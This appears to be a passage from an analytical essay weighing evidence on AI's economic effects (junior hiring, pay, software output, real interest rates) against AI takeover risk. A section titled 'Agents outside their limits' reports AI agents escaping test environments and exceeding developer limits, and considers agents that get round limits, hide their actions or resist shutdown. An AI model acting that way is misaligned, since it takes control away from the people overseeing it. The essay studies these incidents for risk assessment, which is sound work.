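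Deming's point about timing is right, but it doesn't settle whether AI has reduced young people's employment. Their employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. Some decline was therefore likely without AI. But the pandemic rise had been reversed by late 2022, and the other 17 points of decline came afterwards.

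A bigger worry is that ADP's clients may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. The 19% may therefore be about right for office jobs in business but far too high for the whole economy. An International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies, cited by Rost and Stephany, also found fewer job advertisements for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but no significantly larger drop for junior posts.

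Rost and Stephany also cite a September 2026 working paper in which Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. This is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a shop still counts as employed. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%, since growth in other jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones. If both results are right, AI has so far affected which first jobs young people get more than whether they get one, though this could still lower their pay for years.

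The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the weakness, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to do work exposed to AI. But some of them do such work, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed. Something else may be hurting young people generally, with AI adding to the harm in certain jobs.

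### Pay has changed less than hiring

Base pay has followed much the same path in exposed and unexposed jobs, at every age. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, for older and young workers alike. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. The payroll figures leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs, so they could miss a cut in those forms of pay.

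Steady pay doesn't rule out lost income, because pay data leave out people who weren't hired. If pay per worker is unchanged but employment is 19% below where it would have been, young people's total pay from those jobs is also 19% lower than it would have been. Flat pay and weak hiring could be the start of the job losses that Korinek and colleagues find when wages are rigid, or the effects could go no further.

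Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm, claim to see a larger effect. They calculate that productivity in the American industries most exposed to AI is 11 percentage points higher than before 2022, and that wages have lagged further behind productivity in industries where AI can do more of the tasks. If so, labour's share of income is falling in those industries, though wages there may still be rising. They attribute departures from earlier trends to AI, but the pandemic and its aftermath also disrupted those trends. They also disclose that they could profit if AI-related assets rise in value, which is another reason to wait for independent confirmation.

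### More code, but not much more software

Living standards depend on what people end up using, and software is the best place to check whether AI's speed gets that far. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the increases were:

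| Stage of production | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | more than 1,600% |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The effect was even weaker in app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the team examined, but total use of new apps during the apps' first three months has not risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps attracts almost no users.

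The team attributes this to Jones's "weak links", because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, half the value that Korinek and colleagues use for the whole economy. In an invented example with two equally important stages, AI multiplies the output of one by 2.8 and leaves the other unchanged. With an elasticity of 0.5, final output rises by 47%. With 0.25, it rises by 24%, and even unlimited output from the faster stage would raise it by only 26%.

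These results suggest that living standards will rise slowly for as long as people remain the bottleneck, but they don't show how long that will be. The effect on commits grew from 40% with autocomplete to 140% and then 180% as agents arrived. An agent that could review code reliably would speed up review, the stage that now limits the rest. Demirer and colleagues also couldn't observe software that companies build for their own use, which may account for some of the benefit.

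### What interest rates would reveal

Unlike employment figures, which describe the past, the price of a thirty-year bond depends on what investors expect for the next thirty years. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish use this in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* to test whether markets expect transformative AI. They first published the idea in January 2023. The real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation.

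People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then, or if they think they may not live to spend the money. If many people hold either belief, they save less and borrow more, and the interest rate rises.

To derive the rate, take someone who gives up one unit of consumption and lends it for t years at a real rate r. The sacrifice costs u′(c₀), the utility of one more unit today. The loan returns e^(rt) units, each worth u′(c_t) at the time. The lender discounts them by e^(−ρt) for impatience and by e^(−ht) for the chance that everyone has died. If consumption grows at rate g and u′(c) = c^(−γ), the gain equals the cost when

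r = ρ + h + γg

With impatience of 1%, γ at 1, growth of 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2.5%. That is about what thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded through 2025. Growth of 10% would raise the rate to 11%. If γ were 2, each extra point of growth would raise the rate by two points instead of one.

A thirty-year yield averages the rates over the bond's life. When investors are unsure what will happen, the bond's price is an average of its prices under each possibility. This makes a large difference, because the possibilities with high yields have low prices and so add little to the average. The table applies this to several expectations, with γ set to 1.

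| What investors expect over thirty years | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 2.5% |
| A 10% extinction risk, spread evenly | 2.9% |
| A 20% chance of 10% growth from year 11 | 3.1% |
| An extinction risk of 1% a year from year 11 (18% in total) | 3.2% |
| A 50% chance of 10% growth from year 11 | 4.3% |
| Certainty of 10% growth from year 11 | 8.2% |

A yield of 2.5% is strong evidence that investors didn't confidently expect a boom within ten years. It is much weaker evidence that they didn't give a boom a one-in-five chance. It is very weak evidence on whether they saw a 10% risk of extinction, because that risk would add only about a third of a percentage point to the yield.

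An assessor also can't use the test to tell the two claims apart, because a one-in-five chance of a boom and an 18% risk of extinction produce almost the same yield. Even if rates rose by half a point only because investors' views of AI had changed, the assessor wouldn't know whether to raise the estimate of the gains or of the danger.

### Can anyone read the signal?

Other forces move interest rates more than most of the effects in the table do. The thirty-year real yield rose from just below zero at the end of 2021 to about 1.6% at the end of 2022, mainly because central banks were fighting inflation. That rise is roughly three times the effect of a one-in-five chance of a boom. Government borrowing also raises rates, as does borrowing to build data centres, which could happen even if neither claim about AI is true. The starting point is uncertain too. If people's impatience is 0.5% instead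 of 1%, a yield of 2.5% leaves half a point that expectations about AI could explain.

The most common objection is that few bond traders have thought seriously about transformative AI. Chow and his co-authors reply that an investor who has can profit from the others' mistake by borrowing long-term at today's low rates or betting that bond prices will fall. The bet pays as soon as other investors change their minds, which may be long before AI changes the economy. This reply works well for a boom a few years away, but a fund that bets fifteen years too early may lose its clients before it is proved right. An investor who expects extinction could not collect any winnings afterward, and can gain only by borrowing to spend now, which lenders limit, or by selling before the fear spreads. Market prices therefore probably reflect the hope of abundance better than the fear of extinction.

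Workers' fear of losing their jobs can also offset the effect of an expected boom on interest rates. The g in the formula is growth in the saver's own consumption, not in GDP. A worker who expects AI to halve their consumption over thirty years has a g of −2.3%, and would be willing to save at a real rate of −1.3%. If owners expect to become much richer and workers expect to become much poorer, the market rate could look normal even though both groups expect large changes. Expecting a catastrophe that left people alive but poor would also make them more willing to save, so h covers only events that kill savers or make their savings worthless.

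Chow and his co-authors prefer bonds to shares as a guide because faster growth has opposite effects on share prices. It raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which reduce what those profits are worth today.

### Agents outside their limits

Evidence about control has to come from the behaviour of AI systems. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments and acted on real computer systems, exceeding the limits their developers had set. Before that, a sceptic could say that such behaviour occurred only in experiments designed to provoke it.

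The incidents show that leading developers can't yet rely on the limits they set for their AI systems. This weakens any plan that requires containing a more dangerous system while people study it, such as Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and then pause. But much depends on why an agent went past a limit. An agent with vague instructions may get through a gap in a badly configured network, which is a security failure that better engineering can fix. It is more worrying if the agent recognises the limit and gets round it to finish its task, because the same motive would be present in almost any task. It would be worse still if the agent hid what it had done or resisted being switched off, since people correct AI by noticing faults and stopping the system.

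How much AI incidents should raise an estimate of takeover risk depends on how likely they would be if control eventually succeeds. Suppose an assessor put the risk at 5% before considering the incidents, and thinks they were certain to have happened by now if control is going to fail. If they were also 90% likely if control succeeds, because all new software has faults, her estimate should rise only to 5.5%. It should rise to 8% if they were 60% likely, and to 21% if they were 20% likely. Two people can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same report, but each should be able to say how likely they thought the incidents were if control succeeds. Several incidents with the same underlying cause should count roughly as one.

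The number of incidents is a poor measure of whether AI agents are becoming safer. If developers run ten times as many agents and each is half as likely to cause an incident, there will be five times as many incidents. A more useful measure would be the number of incidents per task, for tasks of similar difficulty.

Ending humanity would also take much more than breaking out of a test. An agent would have to keep its access while people tried to remove it, gain power over more important things than a computer network, and either manage without human labour or not care about its own survival. None of the incidents is evidence that AI can run power stations and chip factories by itself. They are relevant to whether AI stays within limits, so an assessor should change only that part of the estimate.

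### Forecasts that don't belong together

Checking both claims against the same evidence often exposes a mismatch, most commonly in the periods they cover. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios stop in 2030, while many risk estimates run to 2100. Someone who sets a 0.5% rise in total pay by 2030 against a 10% risk of extinction by 2100 is comparing four years of benefits with more than seventy years of danger. If the 10% were spread evenly, only about 0.6 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. But the risk may not be spread evenly, and decisions made before 2030 could cause a catastrophe long afterwards. Extending the income forecast to 2100, however rough it becomes, is usually better than cutting the risk estimate down to 2030.

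A mismatch in capability is harder to spot because both forecasts use the same word, "AI". Verschuere and Cameron predict about $2 trillion of extra American output in the long run, assuming AI can do at most about 12% of construction work and 75% of customer service, however good the models get. Like the ceiling in Chen's stress test, this assumption rules out self-sufficient AI, so combining the forecast with the risk of a takeover by such AI means assuming weaker AI for the benefits than for the danger. The opposite mistake is to count the incomes of a fully automated economy but only the risks of today's chatbots.

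An assessor who is unsure how capable AI will become should include that uncertainty in both the income forecast and the risk estimate. She might give a 20% chance that AI exceeds such a ceiling, and a 10% chance of a takeover if it does. The takeover risk is then 2%, and the income forecast should combine a 20% chance of very fast growth with an 80% chance of modest gains. She should estimate the risk of misuse separately for each case.

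### When quiet data mean little

So far, aggregate figures show little effect from AI. Korinek and colleagues point out that this fits a modest scenario, but also the very beginning of an extreme one, because almost all the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027. Someone who gave the extreme scenario a 20% chance, and thought effects this small were 90% likely in that scenario and certain in a milder one, should now lower that chance to 18%. Two more years of such small effects would justify a much larger reduction.

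Verschuere and Cameron, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect a delay while firms reorganise their work around AI, and Verschuere and Cameron add that firms will replace staff even later. Early jobs figures would therefore show little change whether AI's effects are delayed or never become large.

The opposite error is to treat the fall in junior hiring as proof that the extreme scenario has begun. Stronger evidence would be a gap in employment among experienced workers, falling pay in exposed jobs, or software releases that rise as fast as the amount of code. An assessor who writes down beforehand how much each of these would change her estimates will find it harder to explain the results away. She would learn little from any of them about whether people can keep control of the AI.
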